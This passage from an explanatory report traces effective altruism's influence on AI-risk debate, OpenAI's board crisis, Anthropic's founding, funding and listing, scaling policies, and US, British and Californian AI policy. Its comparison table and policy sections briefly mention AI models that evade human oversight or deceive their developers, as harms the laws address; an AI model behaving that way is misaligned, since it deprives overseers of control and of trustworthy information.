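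A team at University College London asked a more open question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and invited them to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% gave existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, breaks down the 3,718 answers that she and her colleagues sorted by hand:

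| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam calls this a "clear corrective" to the extinction hype, and it does suggest that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. But no single worry came close to a majority, so the reasoning that makes extinction a fringe concern would make algorithmic bias one too. Alignment and control is the usual explanation of how AI might cause extinction, and adding it raises the share to about 7%, ahead of bias and level with jobs.

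The two surveys are also more consistent than their headlines suggest. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well name misinformation as her main worry, because it is already happening. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had much the same priorities: 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

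*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a third approach, a Delphi study conducted in late 2025, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its views after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10% even with practical precautions. But a loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates are of little use for judging the risk of extinction.

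Some of the disagreement may exist because not everyone has heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about basic safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or it may be that only people who are already worried study them. If the arguments do persuade people, effective altruists are partly responsible, because they funded much of the writing and teaching that spread them.

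### Did effective altruists cause the attention?

| Event in 2023 | Organiser | Money | Link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 29 March | FLI | Mostly Buterin | People and some arguments |
| TIME article, 29 March | Yudkowsky | None needed | Grants to his institute |
| Hinton's departure, 1 May | Hinton | None needed | None apparent |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | CAIS | Open Philanthropy and FTX, among others | Money and argument |

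Effective altruism can't have been the only reason extinction risk entered public debate in 2023. The movement had money, researchers and a popular book about extinction by 2020, but the public took little notice until people could talk to AI systems themselves. Hinton would surely have left Google even if the movement had never existed. Altman would probably still have testified, since senators wanted to hear from the head of the company that had made ChatGPT.

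Without the EA-linked groups, there would still have been a loud argument about AI in the spring of 2023, including Hinton's warning and perhaps Yudkowsky's, but hundreds of experts and executives would probably not have endorsed the word "extinction" on the same day. According to Roose, CAIS first showed its one-sentence statement to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread to the laboratories, where employees added their names. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had kept their fears private. Gathering the signatures took an organisation with staff, contacts and a settled view of which risk mattered most, and EA donors had funded one. FLI had the money to do the same, but its own letter raised jobs and propaganda as well as loss of control.

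So effective altruists had more influence over how people described the danger than over whether they noticed it. Even that influence had limits. Roose's article about the extinction statement also covered misinformation, lost jobs and biased chatbots, and included sceptics' views. One article doesn't show how the rest of the press divided its coverage. O'Donovan and colleagues write of the "prominence given to these risks in media and policy", but they surveyed researchers rather than counting news stories, so their 3% figure doesn't show that newspapers covered extinction too much.

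## What part did effective altruism play at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but effective altruism had reached their companies in different ways. It came to OpenAI from outside, through a grant and a board seat. Anthropic's founders had been part of EA circles for years, and some of the movement's biggest donors were among the company's first investors.

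### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got no shares in return. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other board member. He planned to visit the office about once a week and to argue for alignment research, early study of the policy problems advanced AI might cause, and good basic research.

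When OpenAI started, it emphasised spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed, because some discoveries might need to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI, though it expected some to arise. It planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI had done anything differently because of their partnership. Outsiders can't easily tell, because boards don't publish their discussions.

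Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, with her brother Dario and five other former OpenAI employees. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group left mainly because its members thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Altman didn't get on.

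The disagreement had been building for some time. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes how Amodei's safety team worried, before training began on GPT-3, that the model might be as capable as a human. Their worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. While OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research, Amodei made much of his team's code private and pushed for reviews of whether publishing a result could be dangerous.

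### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties to the movement.

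The directors said so little about why they had fired Sam Altman that other people supplied their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. In many early accounts, effective altruists had panicked about AI and tried to stop the company from selling it.

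Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in less than a week. Three of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats (Fox Business, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*). Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

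Toner gave her full account in a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that she denied the directors had been frightened by a technical advance. She said that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied to them outright. She gave several examples:

- The board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.
- Altman hadn't told the directors about his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund.
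- He had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, as PYMNTS also reports.
- In October 2023 two executives told the board that they couldn't trust him. According to Gizmodo, they brought screenshots and described "psychological abuse".

The first two complaints are that Altman left things out, which is less serious than lying. The third is the most relevant to effective altruism, because a director who worries about dangerous AI has a special reason to care about safety processes, though a director of any company would object to being given false information about them.

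Other evidence supports Toner on the main point. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, said at the time that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI's new directors then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 they announced its finding that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence, but the company had no obvious reason to clear the old directors of acting on safety fears.

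"EA coup" is a poor description of why the board acted, because half of the directors responsible had no EA ties and much of the evidence came from senior staff. Effective altruism still played some part. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman responded by trying to push her off the board. During the crisis, the directors also asked Amodei whether he would take over OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and he declined. People who believed AI could kill everyone were probably more willing than most directors to risk a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

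Whether or not the firing of Altman was a coup, it failed. The first board after his return had no members with known EA ties, and many people now associated the movement with a bungled attempt to fire a popular chief executive.

### Who founded and funded Anthropic?

Amodei took an interest in effective giving before the movement had a name. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, cites a New York Times investigation that traces his involvement with GiveWell to 2008. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for its blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that treated tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He at first leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's.

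The other founders had ties to effective altruism too. Jared Kaplan recalls talking with Dario Amodei about which charities do the most good when both were doctoral students (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky wrote on their 2017 wedding website that they were "both excited about effective altruism".

The movement's donors supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, according to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz was also an early investor, and FTX put in $500 million, which became a stake of about 8%. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that FTX's bankruptcy managers sold shares for $884 million in 2024. Large technology companies soon provided far more money than these early investors had. Amazon alone has committed up to $33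 billion.

According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (Stock, 2026) retells a former employee's account of being asked in an interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. This is one man's memory, but if it is accurate, the company was looking for something close to an EA attitude to money.

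Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. In 2023 Dario Amodei said he wasn't an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". That was a reasonable answer, since people can share some of a movement's ideas without joining it. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he now denies any link to the movement. His sister, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term "a bit outdated". Her answer is harder to believe because she is married to one of the movement's best-known figures.

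Critics regard the denials as public relations. The philosopher Émile Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). The record supports the narrower claim that people with strong EA ties founded Anthropic, that EA donors helped fund its start, and that it recruited many of its first employees from the movement. It now has about 5,300 employees, and nobody has published a count of how many are effective altruists. The claim that Anthropic's decisions still follow EA thinking is an inference from its history.

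### Should careful people build dangerous technology?

Many effective altruists thought it made sense to join or start an AI company, even though they feared what it might build. They reasoned that someone would soon build very powerful AI whether or not they took part, so it would be better for careful people to be among the leaders. Those people could do safety research on the most capable models, prove that precautions needn't ruin a business, and speak to governments with authority.

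Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be the most careful. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called this "a middle way". He argued that if Anthropic refused to build the technology, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first, and that building it too fast would be reckless. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the essay.

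Opponents reply that even a careful competitor attracts talented people and billions of dollars to AI and gives every other company a reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders had already contributed a lot to AI's progress before they left OpenAI. Several of them, including Amodei, Kaplan and Tom Brown, worked on GPT-3 and on research showing that language models improve predictably as they get bigger. Other companies responded to that research by building bigger models.

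Both sides can cite the events of 2022. Anthropic had a working chatbot that summer and held it back, partly because it didn't want to start a race. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and rushed out ChatGPT. Anthropic's existence seems to have sped up the race even though the company kept to its own rule.

By 2026 Anthropic's defenders could point out that the company had put safety research at the centre of its work and still succeeded commercially. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its rivals had also adopted versions of its safety policy. Opponents could cite the same growth, along with Altman's description of the industry as a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

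Some of Anthropic's strongest critics now come from the AI safety field. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its offices against using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety two months earlier.

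Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without Anthropic, but the company probably made powerful AI arrive a little sooner and made the industry somewhat more careful. Which effect matters more depends on the main obstacle to safety. If companies won't take precautions that researchers already understand, the example of a successful company that does take them is very valuable. If nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI, researchers need time, and Anthropic has probably given them less.

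### From an EA-linked proposal to company policy

Scaling policies are the clearest case of people with EA ties changing what companies do. A scaling policy is a promise by a company to take stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. It works roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
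3. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add specified safeguards, such as better protection against theft, or hold the model back.

The idea came from the testing non-profit METR when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. The link to EA is mainly through people such as the centre's founder, Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited Christiano's group with the framework that inspired it. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies. Karnofsky spent part of 2024 promoting the idea as "if-then commitments" and joined Anthropic in 2025.

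The companies might have adopted something similar anyway. Engineers in other dangerous industries also set limits in advance, and governments worry about biological weapons independently of effective altruism. But the people who first wrote this idea down and those who took it to the companies are known by name, which is not the case for most claims about the movement's influence.

The policies also reflect their authors' priorities. Silva (2026) notes in *Whose Safety?* that they converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could disadvantage Black applicants for jobs or housing without the policy requiring the company to act. Silva mentions two exceptions. NVIDIA's policy covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends serious cases to an ethics committee, while Cohere's covers harm from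 ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

Most companies don't list discrimination in their scaling policies, partly because thresholds suit dangers that appear when a model becomes more capable, and even simple systems can discriminate. Companies can also test for bias under other policies, but the scaling policy is where they say what would make them stop.

Even for catastrophic risks, the policies hold only as long as the companies are willing to keep them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards would be adequate. That rule was supposed to make Anthropic different. Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone, which is the same argument that had justified founding the company.

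### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also tried to limit investors' power over the company. In 2023 the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. They can now appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three.

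The first five trustees included the head of Effective Ventures' American branch, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Christiano. Later appointments have been more conventional. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee.

Anthropic's trustees, who can choose most of the board, could in principle replace a reckless chief executive. OpenAI's directors also had that power but couldn't use it successfully when staff and investors opposed them. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could likewise unite against Anthropic's trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The company can dissolve the trust if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree.

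Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders will also keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. If a vote to dissolve the trust counts as an ordinary matter, the founders could provide the majority themselves. The arrangement does much more to protect Anthropic from impatient investors than to limit the founders' power.

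*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who points out that the trustees have no say in day-to-day decisions, and a former employee, who doubted that they have "any meaningful power". A board majority gives the trustees formal power, but they would have to risk a fight with the founders to use it.

### The stock market listing and the pledges

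Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff have all promised to give away large amounts of stock. The figures in the table come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Source | Size | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
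| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges | Chosen by each employee | $23 billion at $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company's match for those pledges | Up to three shares for each one pledged | $53 billion at $95 | Depends on the pledges |
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 | Up to a year after listing |

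The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. If they fulfill their pledge, each will still have about $4 billion, and they can give away as much as 98% of their shares without losing their part in the controlling vote. The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund.

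Some of the money will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour, including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Peter Singer told Pollard that it was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Dario Amodei gives a different reason for his pledge. He fears that AI will concentrate wealth enough to "break society", and thinks the people it makes rich have a duty to respond.

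Critics see a conflict of interest. Tallarita says that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, its share price will fall and investors will press it to change course. Its employees, who hold about $232 billion in shares, would lose money too. Stock adds that utilitarians are good at persuading themselves that what benefits them is also best for the world. Scharpf (2026) argues more broadly, in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, that the industry uses the movement's ideas to make its wealth look virtuous.

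Giving the shares away only partly solves the problem. A $10 fall in the share price would take about $22 billion from the Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges combined. If bednets could still save a life for every $4,000 at that scale, the lost money would have saved 5.5 million lives. So even an entirely selfless founder would have a reason to protect the share price. Cutting the chance of everyone's death by about 0.07 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation, so a delay that reduced the risk by more than that would be worth the money. But she would have to estimate the reduction herself, with billions of dollars depending on her answer.

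Amodei answered the critics on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that "we will not bend" to business or political pressure. He argued that the new money made it easier to afford to wait. The cash does help, but shareholders who paid for fast growth will want the company to deliver it.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna went further than the founders by moving their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from them. The non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the couple are also the main funders of research meant to keep companies like Anthropic in check.

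## How much did groups linked to effective altruism influence governments?

Effective altruists were funding work on AI policy before ChatGPT's release, so EA-linked groups had people and proposals ready when governments suddenly wanted advice in 2023. These groups contributed to a US executive order and two California bills, and several people with EA ties advised the British government. But military and intelligence officials and technology companies wanted some of the same policies, and governments seldom say whose advice they took. The best evidence of influence is a group's own proposal appearing in the final text. The presence of someone with EA ties in the relevant office is weaker evidence, because that person may not have influenced the decision.

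### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees helping to write AI rules.

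The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. It looks for people who know about AI or biotechnology, trains them in policymaking for about ten weeks, and helps them find a host. Horizon then pays them to work there for a year or two, mostly on a base salary of $105,000. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay people who work in government. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), by a privacy group's lawyer, describes an earlier case of outside funding, in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

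Horizon is linked to effective altruism mainly through its funding. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided $2.9 million to start it, and Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's other donors include the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative investor who co-founded Palantir.

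Many of Politico's sources thought the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to potentially write its own laws. Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, but Dustin Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic at the time, so Stretton's criticism had some merit. Other critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

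Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that it refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policies. Some fellows had worked on checking AI tools for equity, and one had helped run the government's free COVID test programme. Some have also published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

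This is a good answer to the charge that Horizon gives its fellows orders, but a donor can influence Congress without giving orders. If Open Philanthropy funds people who understand advanced AI to work in Congress, Congress will probably give the subject more attention, whatever each fellow thinks about it.

The Horizon fellowship provided very good access to lawmakers, but it is much harder to find a law that a fellow changed. Horizon says one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks hosted another, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill and hasn't passed Blumenthal's licensing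 plan either.

Horizon kept growing despite the bad publicity. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, reports more than 50 placements and says that every fellow who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A Rutgers notice shows that Horizon was recruiting again in 2026 for jobs starting by August 2027.

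### RAND and Biden's executive order

The strongest evidence of influence in Washington concerns the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, helped to draft it. RAND isn't an EA organisation, but its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had many ties to the movement. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

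Politico reported RAND's role in December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, recounts the report in a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). According to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which covers safety and security. RAND's spokesman said RAND had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz adds that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk.

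Cruz's letter is a hostile source. It presents the order as a plan to censor Americans, and it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND's proposals are on the public record, so anyone can compare them with the order:

- In April 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), Matheny asked the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models.
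- In June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he suggested that companies report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs.
- In September Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, repeated the figure. Jeff Alstott was a RAND scientist who had also worked in Biden's White House.
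- In October the order used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on large clusters.

The order uses the same law, the same threshold and much the same reports, which would be very unlikely if RAND's advice had made no difference. But similar ideas were circulating elsewhere. In July the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, proposed in comments to the government that data centres be tracked and that the identity of customers who use a lot of computing power be checked (CNAS, 2023). CNAS isn't a fully independent example, because Open Philanthropy had also funded its AI work.

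Cruz exaggerates in claiming that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Alstott wanted the government to require developers to protect their models from theft. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) only requires them to report what protection they have. He wanted cluster owners to check the identity of anyone training a very large model, but the order's checks apply to foreign customers. Most importantly, he wanted independent experts to assess advanced models, with unsafe ones possibly held back. The order asks developers to hand over their own test results and gives nobody the power to stop a release. RAND got the White House to collect information, but not to require the safeguards that the information was meant to support.

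RAND's part was also limited to a fraction of a very long order. Other sections deal with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and build partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published before ChatGPT came out. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

People with EA ties worked in the White House before RAND sent its drafts. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports from government records that Matheny worked there from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so EA donors weren't funding his work the way they funded Horizon's fellows. He says he followed the ethics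 rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them. That is a likely explanation here, since many people in Washington with no interest in effective altruism also wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army.

### Britain's summit and institute

Britain changed direction faster than the United States. On 29 March 2023, the day of the pause letter, its government published a white paper that promised "pro-innovation" regulation and contained very little about extinction. For the time being, the government would create no new regulator or law. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own areas.

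Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the world's first summit on AI safety. Events had moved quickly in between:

- In April the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models.
- On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street.
- On 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, he said that the government was looking very carefully at the risk.
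- On 7 June he announced the summit.

Sunak then chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor whose holdings included Anthropic, and he had warned in the Financial Times that spring about a race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy. A deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also sat on the board. The taskforce's first partners included Christiano's organisation and the Center for AI Safety. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, was an entrepreneur with no obvious EA ties.

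Hogarth and Christiano took up their roles after Sunak had announced the summit, so they can't have been the reason he wanted one. He had listened to the heads of the AI companies in May, and he wanted Britain to lead in AI, with Google DeepMind already based in London. The extinction statement, produced by an organisation funded by EA donors, seems to have influenced him too. Hogarth and Christiano probably had more influence over what the taskforce did.

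The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a declaration (UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but its agenda for future work concerns the most advanced models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments discussed safety testing with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (UK government's *Safety Testing*, 2023).

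The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff have included prominent people from the AI safety field. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had helped build the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist before he took charge of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The institute is the most durable result of the movement's contact with governments, although taxpayers provide most of its budget.

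### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the most ambitious of these policies because it would have made safety measures compulsory. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, lists three "sponsors", the Californian term for outside groups that help to develop a bill and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and has no obvious link to effective altruism. Encode Justice is a youth group that started in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms to decide who gets bail, a typical AI ethics cause.

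The bill covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that it defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included similar damage done by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime for a person.

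RAND's ideas had reached California by then. The bill's 10^26 threshold and its definition of a large computing cluster came from Biden's order. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill also required the owners of such clusters to check who their customers were, as Matheny and Alstott had proposed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He said it would apply strict rules to large models even when they did something trivial, and might not cover small models that made decisions about people's lives. He worried that this would give the public a "false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

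Many technology companies had fought the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) indicates. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among them. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A year later, Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53. Economic Security California Action and Encode were again among the sponsors, according to the California Legislature (2025). The third sponsor this time was the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund. The table compares the two bills' main provisions, using the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

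| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Developers must publish and follow one | The same, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban on release | No ban |
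| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the sort of threshold he had criticised in his veto. The bigger change from the vetoed bill was that companies no longer had to build an off-switch, pay for annual audits or hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This suggests that the burden on companies had mattered more to him than the threshold, although he had also commissioned an expert report in the meantime, and SB 53 follows its emphasis on transparency.

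Legislators narrowed the bill further before it passed, with late amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The law that supporters won mostly requires companies to do in public what the leading ones had already promised to do.

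### Which harms do the texts cover?

| Harm | Executive order, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Reports on tests for weapons and hacking | Special concern about hacking and biotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Reports on models that could evade human oversight | Concern about "issues of control" | Serious crimes by barely supervised models | Models that evade control or deceive their developers |
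| Discrimination | Guidance on hiring, housing, benefits and criminal justice | A mention of fairness and bias | No | No |
| Labour | Studies of job losses and guidance for employers | Employment only as a field where AI is in use | No | No |
| Privacy | Reviews of the personal data that agencies buy, and research on protecting it | A mention | No | No |

The order is by far the broadest of the four, and EA-linked groups are known to have worked on only one part of it. The Californian bills, which had EA-linked sponsors from the start, cover only severe harm. But a single bill needn't cover every risk, and Newsom's veto message mentions more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, on risks such as deepfakes and threats to privacy.

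### Would governments have acted anyway?

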